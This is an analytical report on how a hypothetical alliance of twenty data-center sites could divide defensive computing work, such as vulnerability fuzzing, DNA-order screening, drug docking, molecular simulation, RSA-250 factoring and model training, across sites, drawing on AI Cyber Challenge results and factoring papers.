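OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2025, about half of its compute went to serving users and half to research and development. Research and development took a larger share in 2024, but most of that went to experiments rather than the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports a similar pattern and includes figures for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

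Serving divides almost perfectly between sites. Experiments probably divide well too, since a developer can run many at once and most should fit within one large site. A developer could therefore use scattered sites for well over half of its compute without training one model across them. But the final pre-training run matters more than its share of compute suggests, because it produces the new base model that the developer then improves and serves.

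In reinforcement learning, the ratio of generation to training limits how many sites can help. INTELLECT-3 used 44 servers to generate rollouts and 16 to train the model. At this ratio, one training site could use the rollouts of fewer than three others. To use all twenty sites in one run, the alliance would need about five for training and fifteen for rollouts, and the five training sites would have to synchronize with one another. The alliance could also run several smaller projects at once, such as one for programming and one for mathematics, but it would then have several specialized models instead of one.

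Jaghouar and colleagues expect generation to take a growing share of the compute. As tasks get harder, fewer rollouts succeed, so a model needs more attempts for each one it can learn from. If a run needed nineteen times as many chips for generation as for updates, one site could handle the updates while all the others generated rollouts.

Chips that normally serve users could provide some of this capacity. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) cites a system called ROSE that borrows serving GPUs to generate rollouts, including GPUs in other clusters. However, a developer can't always redirect the chips that run its models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft also offer OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to their own customers, and that the developers may have no control over those machines. An alliance would need agreements with both the developers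 and the cloud companies to count on such chips.

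## Which defensive tasks divide across sites and which need one cluster

In a crisis, the alliance would have to choose which tasks to run at its twenty sites. The number of sites a task can use depends on what its parts must exchange, how often, and what the alliance loses if those parts have to wait. The table summarizes this for a range of defensive tasks.

| Task | What the parts exchange | How often | What slow lines cost |
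|---|---|---|---|
| Searching code for vulnerabilities | Useful test inputs, lists of findings | Minutes to hours | Some duplicated work |
| Testing patches | Results | Once per patch | Almost nothing |
| Judging logs and alerts | Almost nothing | Rarely | Almost nothing |
| Tracing one intrusion | Records of shared accounts and addresses | At every step of the trail | Time, which helps the attacker |
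| Screening DNA orders | Counts of suspicious matches | Once per order or less | Later detection of split orders |
| Docking candidate drugs | Ranked lists | Once per stage | Minutes |
| Many short molecular simulations | Finished simulations | Hours to days | Almost nothing |
| One long molecular simulation | Positions of neighbouring atoms | Many times a second | Nearly all computing time |
| Factoring, collecting relations | Finished relations | Once per job | Almost nothing |
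| Factoring, matrix step | Gigabytes of intermediate results | About once a second | Half of the computing time or more |
| Pre-training, full synchronization | Gradients | Every few seconds | Most of the computing time |
| Pre-training with DiLoCo | Compressed updates | Every few minutes | Some of the model's quality |

Some tasks that divide well still need a shared list, such as a record of what the sites have already found. These tasks still aren't tightly coupled, because an ordinary server can keep the list and the sites can carry on working if the list is a few minutes out of date.

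### Searching software for vulnerabilities

The best evidence comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems spent about 143 hours searching open-source programs for security flaws and writing patches for them without human help. The organizers had planted most of the flaws. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the code and results of all seven systems. Many of these researchers had competed in the challenge, some on the winning team.

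ARPA-H, a health research agency that ran the challenge with DARPA, reports in *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* that the teams found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities and patched 43. DARPA gives these results as 86% and 68%. It describes the 68% as a share of the vulnerabilities the teams had identified, but 43 is 68% of all 63 and 80% of the 54. The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. ARPA-H counted 18 of these and 11 patches, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the teams had patched 12.

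DARPA's often-quoted cost is about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a task as any successful proof of a flaw, patch, judgment of an alert, or report that links these together. The teams spent $359,000 in total, so if DARPA divided this by the number of successes, there were about 2,360 successes, which must include many duplicates. Dividing by the 54 different vulnerabilities patched (43 planted and 11 real) gives about $6,600 each. This is still cheap, especially since the total covers seven teams doing the same work in parallel.

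All seven systems used fuzzing, in which a program feeds many altered inputs to the software until something crashes. The inputs go through harnesses, small programs that each test one part of the software, and different machines can run different harnesses. To measure how hard the challenges were, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the harnesses with planted flaws, using 16 processor cores per harness for up to six hours. It found 34 of the 63 vulnerabilities over three runs. The final had 301 harnesses, so one pass over all of them would take at most 29,000 core-hours, or about nine days on one server with 128 cores. The alliance could use twenty sites to search tens of thousands of code bases, but it doesn't need that many for the 24 in the final.

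Fuzzers work better if they share inputs that reach new parts of the code, and six of the seven teams synchronized these inputs between machines. The input files are usually small, and if they arrive late, several fuzzers may discover the same path independently. The language models in these systems could also work separately, each trying to trigger or patch a different suspected flaw.

Patch testing divides across sites just as well. To test a patch, a system rebuilds the program, checks that the crash no longer happens and runs the project's own tests. Building one of the projects took between 16 seconds and about eight minutes.

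Removing duplicate findings can't be divided across sites, because it means comparing each new crash with all the earlier ones. This comparison was hard. Five planted flaws in one program differed only by line number, and systems that grouped crashes too coarsely treated them as one. At the other extreme, one team submitted over 1,200 proofs of a single vulnerability. Choosing patches can't be divided either, because one patch may fix several crashes. Four teams looked for the smallest set of patches that covered all known crashes, and one of them did this only once an hour. An alliance could therefore tolerate long delays in these tasks, provided all findings reach the same list.

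The systems failed more often because of poor engineering than because of slow communication. The team that sent the 1,200 proofs came last after its central scheduler ran out of memory, which stopped the whole system. Two others stopped making progress around the time they received Wireshark, a program whose compiled test files took up about a terabyte of disk space. Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability explains most of the gap between the scores. An alliance should give each site its own queue of work so that it can keep working if the coordinator fails.

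After the final, DARPA offered the seven teams $1.4 million in prizes for using their systems on important open-source software. By the time the program ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities, according to Cybersecurity Dive. DARPA also looked at how the teams worked with the software's maintainers. If an alliance searches thousands of projects at once, maintainers' time to review patches may well become the bottleneck, because more computing doesn't give them more of it.

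### Logs, alerts and intrusions

Most logs are easiest to analyze at the site that produces them. If a site produces 10 terabytes of logs a day, sending them elsewhere at 10 Gbps takes more than two hours. A model at the site can read them immediately and send on only the suspicious entries. Different machines can also process different alerts, in any order.

The AI Cyber Challenge included a small test of alert triage. The systems received 13 alerts like those from tools that scan code without running it, and 8 of the alerts were correct. Two teams that let a language model judge every alert got 10 and 9 right. This is weak evidence that the models were useful, since a system that called every alert correct would have got 8. Other teams accepted an alert only if it matched a crash they had already found. Triage can therefore benefit from other sites' findings, but the sites need to share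 only a short list of known crashes.

Tracing one intrusion across many networks is harder to divide. An attacker might steal a password at one organization, use it to enter a supplier's network, and then reach a third victim. Each network's logs hold only part of the trail, and investigators don't know what to ask the supplier until they have found the stolen password. They can still follow a single trail over slow connections between sites, because if it has 50 steps and each question to another site takes a second, the delay is less than a minute.

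Searching all the networks for trails nobody has noticed yet is much harder. Some accounts and servers connect to almost everything, so investigators should follow Liao's advice for such networks and gather the relevant records in one cluster. The sites can first remove routine events to reduce the volume, but this may also remove the one login that connects two parts of the attack. The members would also have to let each other see these records, which may be a bigger obstacle than the lines between sites.

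### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order can check each order for sequences from dangerous pathogens. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) describes SecureDNA, a free system that does this. The part of the system that runs at a DNA company or on a synthesis machine can process more than 100 base pairs per second on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, so it can process a gene of 1,000 base pairs in under ten seconds.

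Some laboratories have their own synthesis machines, and a user could swap the bottles for the four DNA bases so that a harmless-looking order produces something else. There are 24 ways to arrange the bottles, and SecureDNA can check all of them. Even if this took 24 times as long, screening the gene would take only four minutes.

The orders don't depend on one another, but someone might split a dangerous sequence between several companies, and detecting this requires combining information from all of them. SecureDNA gives companies and machines certificates and records how many matches to known hazards come from each. This record helps, but linking orders from different companies to the same customer would require more than a count of matches. Either way, the work needs very little computing, so the alliance's 200,000 chips would add almost nothing to DNA screening, which depends mainly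 on how many companies take part.

### Docking candidate drugs

If the crisis is a new disease, the alliance might search for drugs that block one of the pathogen's proteins. A docking program tests whether a molecule fits into a pocket on the protein and estimates how strongly it would bind. *Large-Scale Docking in the Cloud* calls this work "embarrassingly parallel", meaning that it splits into parts that can run independently. A cluster of 1,000 cores screened 138 million molecules in less than two days, or about 1.25 seconds per molecule on one core. The same cluster would need more than two months for 4.5 billion molecules, but twenty such clusters could screen them in a little over three days.

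The sites have to return very little. If the alliance wants the best 10,000 molecules, each site needs to send only its own best 10,000, because a molecule that ranks lower at its own site can't be among the best 10,000 overall. The coordinator then has to sort at most 200,000 results.

*AI-guided pipeline for protein–protein interaction drug discovery identifies a SARS-CoV-2 inhibitor* describes a staged search for a drug against the virus that causes COVID-19, using a cluster at the Max Delbrück Center in Berlin and a supercomputer in Jülich. Researchers docked about 350 million molecules quickly, then docked the best 10 million again with two more careful programs. About 2,000 molecules were in the top 10,000 of both programs. The second stage couldn't start until the researchers had ranked the results of the first. But if every site already has the library, the list of 10 million molecules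 for the second stage is only 80 megabytes, at eight bytes per molecule.

Even independent jobs don't always use all the machines efficiently. Lu, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Redesigning Vina@QNLM for Ultra-Large-Scale Molecular Docking and Screening on a Sunway Supercomputer*, spread docking over more than 10 million cores of a single supercomputer and achieved 56% of the ideal speed-up for a fixed amount of work. Handing out jobs takes time, and some cores run out of work before the others finish, so twenty sites could have similar losses. An alliance could reduce these losses by sending each site large blocks of molecules to be divided there.

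A better method can help virtual screening far more than additional sites can. *A Review on Parallel Virtual Screening Softwares for High-Performance Computers* reports that one group docked a billion compounds within 21 hours. *Exploring Chemical Spaces in the Billion Range* reports that brute-force searches have used more than 27,000 GPUs. Newer methods avoid docking most of the library. Some dock small building blocks first and extend only the promising ones. Others dock a sample and train a model to predict the remaining scores. These methods work in rounds that each depend on the previous one, but the work within a round can still be divided across sites.

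*V-synthes2* gives a figure of about 38,400 CPU-hours for searching 36 billion compounds by starting from building blocks. At the speed of the 1,000-core cluster, docking all of them would take about 12.5 million core-hours, over 300 times as much. This comparison is rough because the two projects used different programs and processors. The faster method may also miss molecules whose building blocks score poorly by themselves. Still, an alliance that docked every compound across all twenty sites could easily be slower than a single site that started from building blocks.

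### One long simulation or many short ones

Docking treats the protein as mostly rigid, but proteins constantly change shape, and a pocket where a drug could bind may open only occasionally. Researchers simulate these changes with molecular dynamics, which calculates the forces on every atom, moves the atoms a tiny distance and repeats. A typical step covers about two femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second), so simulating a microsecond takes about 500 million steps.

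If two sites 1,000 kilometres apart each simulated half of the atoms, they would have to exchange the positions of atoms near the boundary at every step, and each signal would take at least 5 milliseconds. For one microsecond of motion, they would spend 29 days waiting. With the 9-microsecond delay that Epoch AI assumes inside a cluster, the waiting would take 75 minutes. For a millisecond of motion, it would take 79 years across the two sites and 52 days inside a cluster. More bandwidth wouldn't shorten these waits. A long simulation of this kind therefore has to run inside one cluster, preferably on a few chips very close together.

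Many short simulations can sometimes replace a long one. If a protein pocket opens at random about once per millisecond, and the opening itself is quick, a single one-millisecond simulation has a 63% chance of showing at least one opening. A thousand independent one-microsecond simulations together have the same chance, and a thousand machines can run them without exchanging data. Folding@home got useful results from volunteers' computers by splitting its work this way.

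Separate short simulations don't work if the protein has to go through several slow changes before the pocket opens, because none of them would last long enough to show the whole process. Researchers can start new simulations where earlier ones ended and combine the results statistically, but they have to choose the starting points well and collect the results after each round. Collecting results once per round takes much less communication than exchanging data at every step.

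In weather modeling, a single detailed simulation of a toxic cloud is tightly coupled and needs one cluster, while fifty forecasts with slightly different winds are independent and can be divided across sites. If the alliance is unsure about the wind, the fifty forecasts may be more useful.

### Factoring RSA-250

Much of the encryption on the internet relies on RSA, whose public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers. Anyone who can factor the product can break the key. Defenders therefore need to know which key lengths an attacker could factor, and the most convincing way to show that a length is within reach is to factor a number of that length. Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm*, mention a network switch they bought in 2018 that came with a 768-bit key by default, although researchers had factored a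 number of that length in 2009.

The largest number they factored was RSA-250, a test number with 250 digits (829 bits). They used the number field sieve, which looks for two numbers *x* and *y* whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by *N*, the number to be factored. *N* then divides (*x* − *y*)(*x* + *y*), and *x* − *y* has a good chance of being divisible by just one of *N*'s two prime factors.

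Such squares are too rare to find directly, so the method builds them from smaller pieces. The numbers 6, 10 and 15 are not squares, but 6 = 2 × 3, 10 = 2 × 5 and 15 = 3 × 5, so their product contains each prime twice and equals 30². The two main steps do the same with much larger numbers:

1. Relation collection. Computers search for billions of relations, which are pairs of numbers that split into fairly small primes.
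2. Matrix step. One computation finds a selection of relations whose product contains every prime an even number of times. This means solving a system of hundreds of millions of equations.

Factoring RSA-250 took about 2,700 core-years, 2,450 for relation collection and 250 for the matrix step. Relation collection can be divided across sites almost perfectly because, as Boudot and colleagues write, its jobs don't need to communicate with one another. For RSA-240, a slightly smaller number they factored in the same way, they used machines at several computing centers. Other users could reclaim some of these machines at any time. A server handed out pieces of work and reissued any that didn't come back.

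The matrix step repeatedly multiplies a matrix by a vector, and each multiplication needs the result of the previous one. For RSA-240, groups of eight servers with fast links took 1.3 seconds per multiplication, and about 30% of that time went to communication. By the formula Boudot and colleagues give, each group had to do about 1.65 million multiplications in a row in the longest phase. This takes 25 days without interruptions. (It actually took 37 because the team didn't always have the machines.)

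The vector had 282 million 64-bit entries, or about 18 gigabits. If the servers in a group were at different sites and had to send the whole vector over a 1 Gbps line each time, the phase would take about a year, or a little over seven weeks at 10 Gbps. This estimate is simplified, because the servers exchange parts of the vector in a more complicated pattern, but it suggests that a dispersed matrix step would be slow but possible over fast lines.

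A better way to use several sites is to start the method from several vectors, each of which produces its own sequence of multiplications independently. *Factorization of a 768-bit RSA modulus* (Kleinjung, Aoki and colleagues, 2010) reports that for RSA-768, the 768-bit number factored in 2009, up to eight such jobs ran on clusters in France, Japan and Switzerland, and the matrix step took less than four months. The paper adds that researchers first divided this step between clusters for 2^1039 − 1, a number whose special form makes it easier to factor. That computation used four clusters at two locations.

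*Using a grid platform for solving large sparse linear systems over GF(2)* (Kleinjung, Nussbaum and Thomé) gives the amounts of data for RSA-768. Each cluster needed a copy of the prepared matrix (75 GB) and a starting vector (1.43 GB). In the first and longest phase, each cluster did about 565,000 multiplications and produced 8 kilobytes of results from each, or 4.5 GB in total. The servers within the cluster had to exchange a 1.43 GB vector after every multiplication, which comes to about 800 terabytes if each entry moves only once. Nearly all the traffic therefore stayed inside the clusters.

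Between the first and last phases, one computation has to combine the results of all the sequences. Kleinjung and colleagues write that this computation doesn't suit scattered clusters, though it took only two days. It requires more work as the number of sequences grows, so the alliance couldn't split the matrix step into hundreds of jobs. For RSA-250, the settings allowed eight sequences.

The claim that relation collection can be divided across sites while the matrix step needs fast links is therefore broadly right, but the fast links only have to connect a few servers. The RSA-240 factorization used four groups of eight servers, which any of the alliance's sites could provide.

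The matrix step still limits how much adding machines can help. With 100,000 cores, the alliance could collect the relations for RSA-240 in about three days, but the matrix step would then take weeks. The alliance could shorten that step by collecting extra relations. For RSA-768, Kleinjung and colleagues collected about twice as many relations as they strictly needed, which gave them a smaller matrix. An alliance with many scattered machines and few good clusters should probably do the same.

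### Eight sites of 125 megawatts

Training a new model before a deadline is the hardest of these tasks to spread over many sites, because a shorter deadline requires more chips and leaves less time for each exchange of data between them. The alliance would need either very fast connections between sites or DiLoCo, which trains less efficiently as replicas are added.

A simple example shows how much this matters. Eight data centers each use 125 megawatts (MW), so a list of the country's computing power would show 1,000 MW. The useful total depends on the task:

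- 1,000 MW for independent jobs;
- about 670 MW for low-communication training, if eight replicas need 1.5 times as much computing as a single site to reach the same quality (1,000 / 1.5 = 667);
- 125 MW for a job that can't leave one site.

These figures assume that all sites have the same chips, stay available the whole time and don't wait for the lines. The factor of 1.5 is Epoch AI's estimate for eight DiLoCo replicas. It fits a model with about 550 million weights, thousands of times smaller than the largest current ones, so the middle figure is the least certain:

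| Assumption | Useful total for one training run |
|---|---|
| Four replicas of two sites each, 6% more computing | 940 MW |
| Eight replicas, 1.35 times the computing, as measured at 2.4 billion weights | 740 MW |
| Eight replicas, 1.5 times the computing | 670 MW |
| The same, with one site out of action | 580 MW |
| The same, with all sites but idle 14% of the time | 570 MW |
| Eight replicas, twice the computing | 500 MW |

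The first row needs fast lines within each pair of sites. The idle time in the fifth row comes from INTELLECT-1's training with servers in the United States and Europe. If the lines between all eight sites were very good, the developer could avoid DiLoCo. NVIDIA lost only 4% when it split a run between two sites, but nobody has published a similar measurement for eight.

The penalty has shrunk with model size in most experiments, so the true figure for a large model could be above 740 MW. It could also be well below 500 MW if the sites synchronize rarely or the settings don't suit the model. But the dispersed run would still be better than using one site unless the penalty reached a factor of eight. If several sites can train a model together, pooling them is therefore very likely to be worthwhile.

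The other two figures can also mislead. With losses like those Lu and colleagues reported, 1,000 MW of independent jobs would be equivalent to only 560 MW. The 125 MW figure applies to one job at a time, so a defender with eight different jobs that each need a cluster can keep all eight sites busy. The matrix step for RSA-240 would use only a tiny part of one site.

### A better model or more copies?

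The main objection to counting scattered chips as defensive capacity is that a defender may need a better model rather than more copies of an existing one. If the attackers' model can find flaws that the defender's model can't, running the defender's model at twenty sites might find twenty times as many easy flaws and still miss the dangerous ones.

A simple calculation supports part of this objection. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

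*1 − (1 − p)^k*

Suppose one site can make 1,000 attempts at each problem and twenty sites can make 20,000. If the model succeeds once in 100 attempts, one site is already almost certain to solve the problem. If it succeeds once in 100,000, the other nineteen sites raise the chance from 1% to 18%. If it never succeeds, they don't help. Real attempts are less independent than in this example, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

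The AI Cyber Challenge shows that better tools can matter more than additional search. Together, the seven systems found 22 planted vulnerabilities that the ordinary fuzzer missed in the laboratory, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this mostly to language models. Fifteen of the 22 were in recent code changes, which a model could read to work out what might go wrong. No team patched seven of the Java vulnerabilities, and none found some flaws protected by several layers of encryption. Zhang and colleagues also describe a jump in ability in early 2026 with newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and a defender who kept running 2025 models on more chips would have missed that improvement.

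The same competition provides evidence for the opposite view. Trail of Bits, which came second, avoided the most expensive reasoning models and divided the work into small, well-defined tasks for cheaper ones. The winning team ran eight different patching programs and used the first valid result. Teams that spent more on language models generally scored higher, with only one pair out of order. More search may not have caused the higher scores, since a system that crashed early also stopped spending. About half of the vulnerabilities were within reach of basic methods, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that applied these reliably would have finished in the top three. Better engineering and more copies of the system would probably help a lot with ordinary flaws across many programs.

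Searching more helps most when a program can check the answers. A crash proves that a flaw exists, so the defender can try thousands of inputs and keep the ones that cause a crash. Patches are much harder to check. When Zhang and colleagues tested two simple patching programs, experts rejected 38% and 46% of the patches that had passed every automatic test. Some only hid the crash, and others changed what the program did. Generating twenty times as many patches would also give experts twenty times as many to review. Docking has a similar problem, since laboratories still have to make and test the best molecules.

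Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further for a particular task, falls between the two. It needs far less computing than pre-training, and most runs should fit on one site. If a run uses reinforcement learning, other sites can generate the rollouts, as they did for Cursor's programming model.

However, there is little evidence so far that fine-tuning would be enough for defenders. Only two teams in the AI Cyber Challenge fine-tuned open models, and only one of them used the result in the final. Zhang and colleagues explain that clever prompts for commercial models were cheaper and more predictable. INTELLECT-2 also improved very little on a model that had already been trained extensively. Fine-tuning seems most promising when defenders have good examples that the model's developer lacked, such as records of past attacks on their own networks.

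The defender may not have to train the better model itself. In the final, about 94% of the teams' spending on language models went to Anthropic and OpenAI. If a developer has already trained a stronger model on its own campus and lets the alliance run it, the twenty sites can use it as easily as the old one. For most of the tasks above, such an agreement would probably help the alliance more than the ability to pre-train a model together. The alliance would still be in trouble if the developer refused, or if the attackers had the best model. A new pre-training run takes months, so the alliance would have to start one long before it knew it needed the model.
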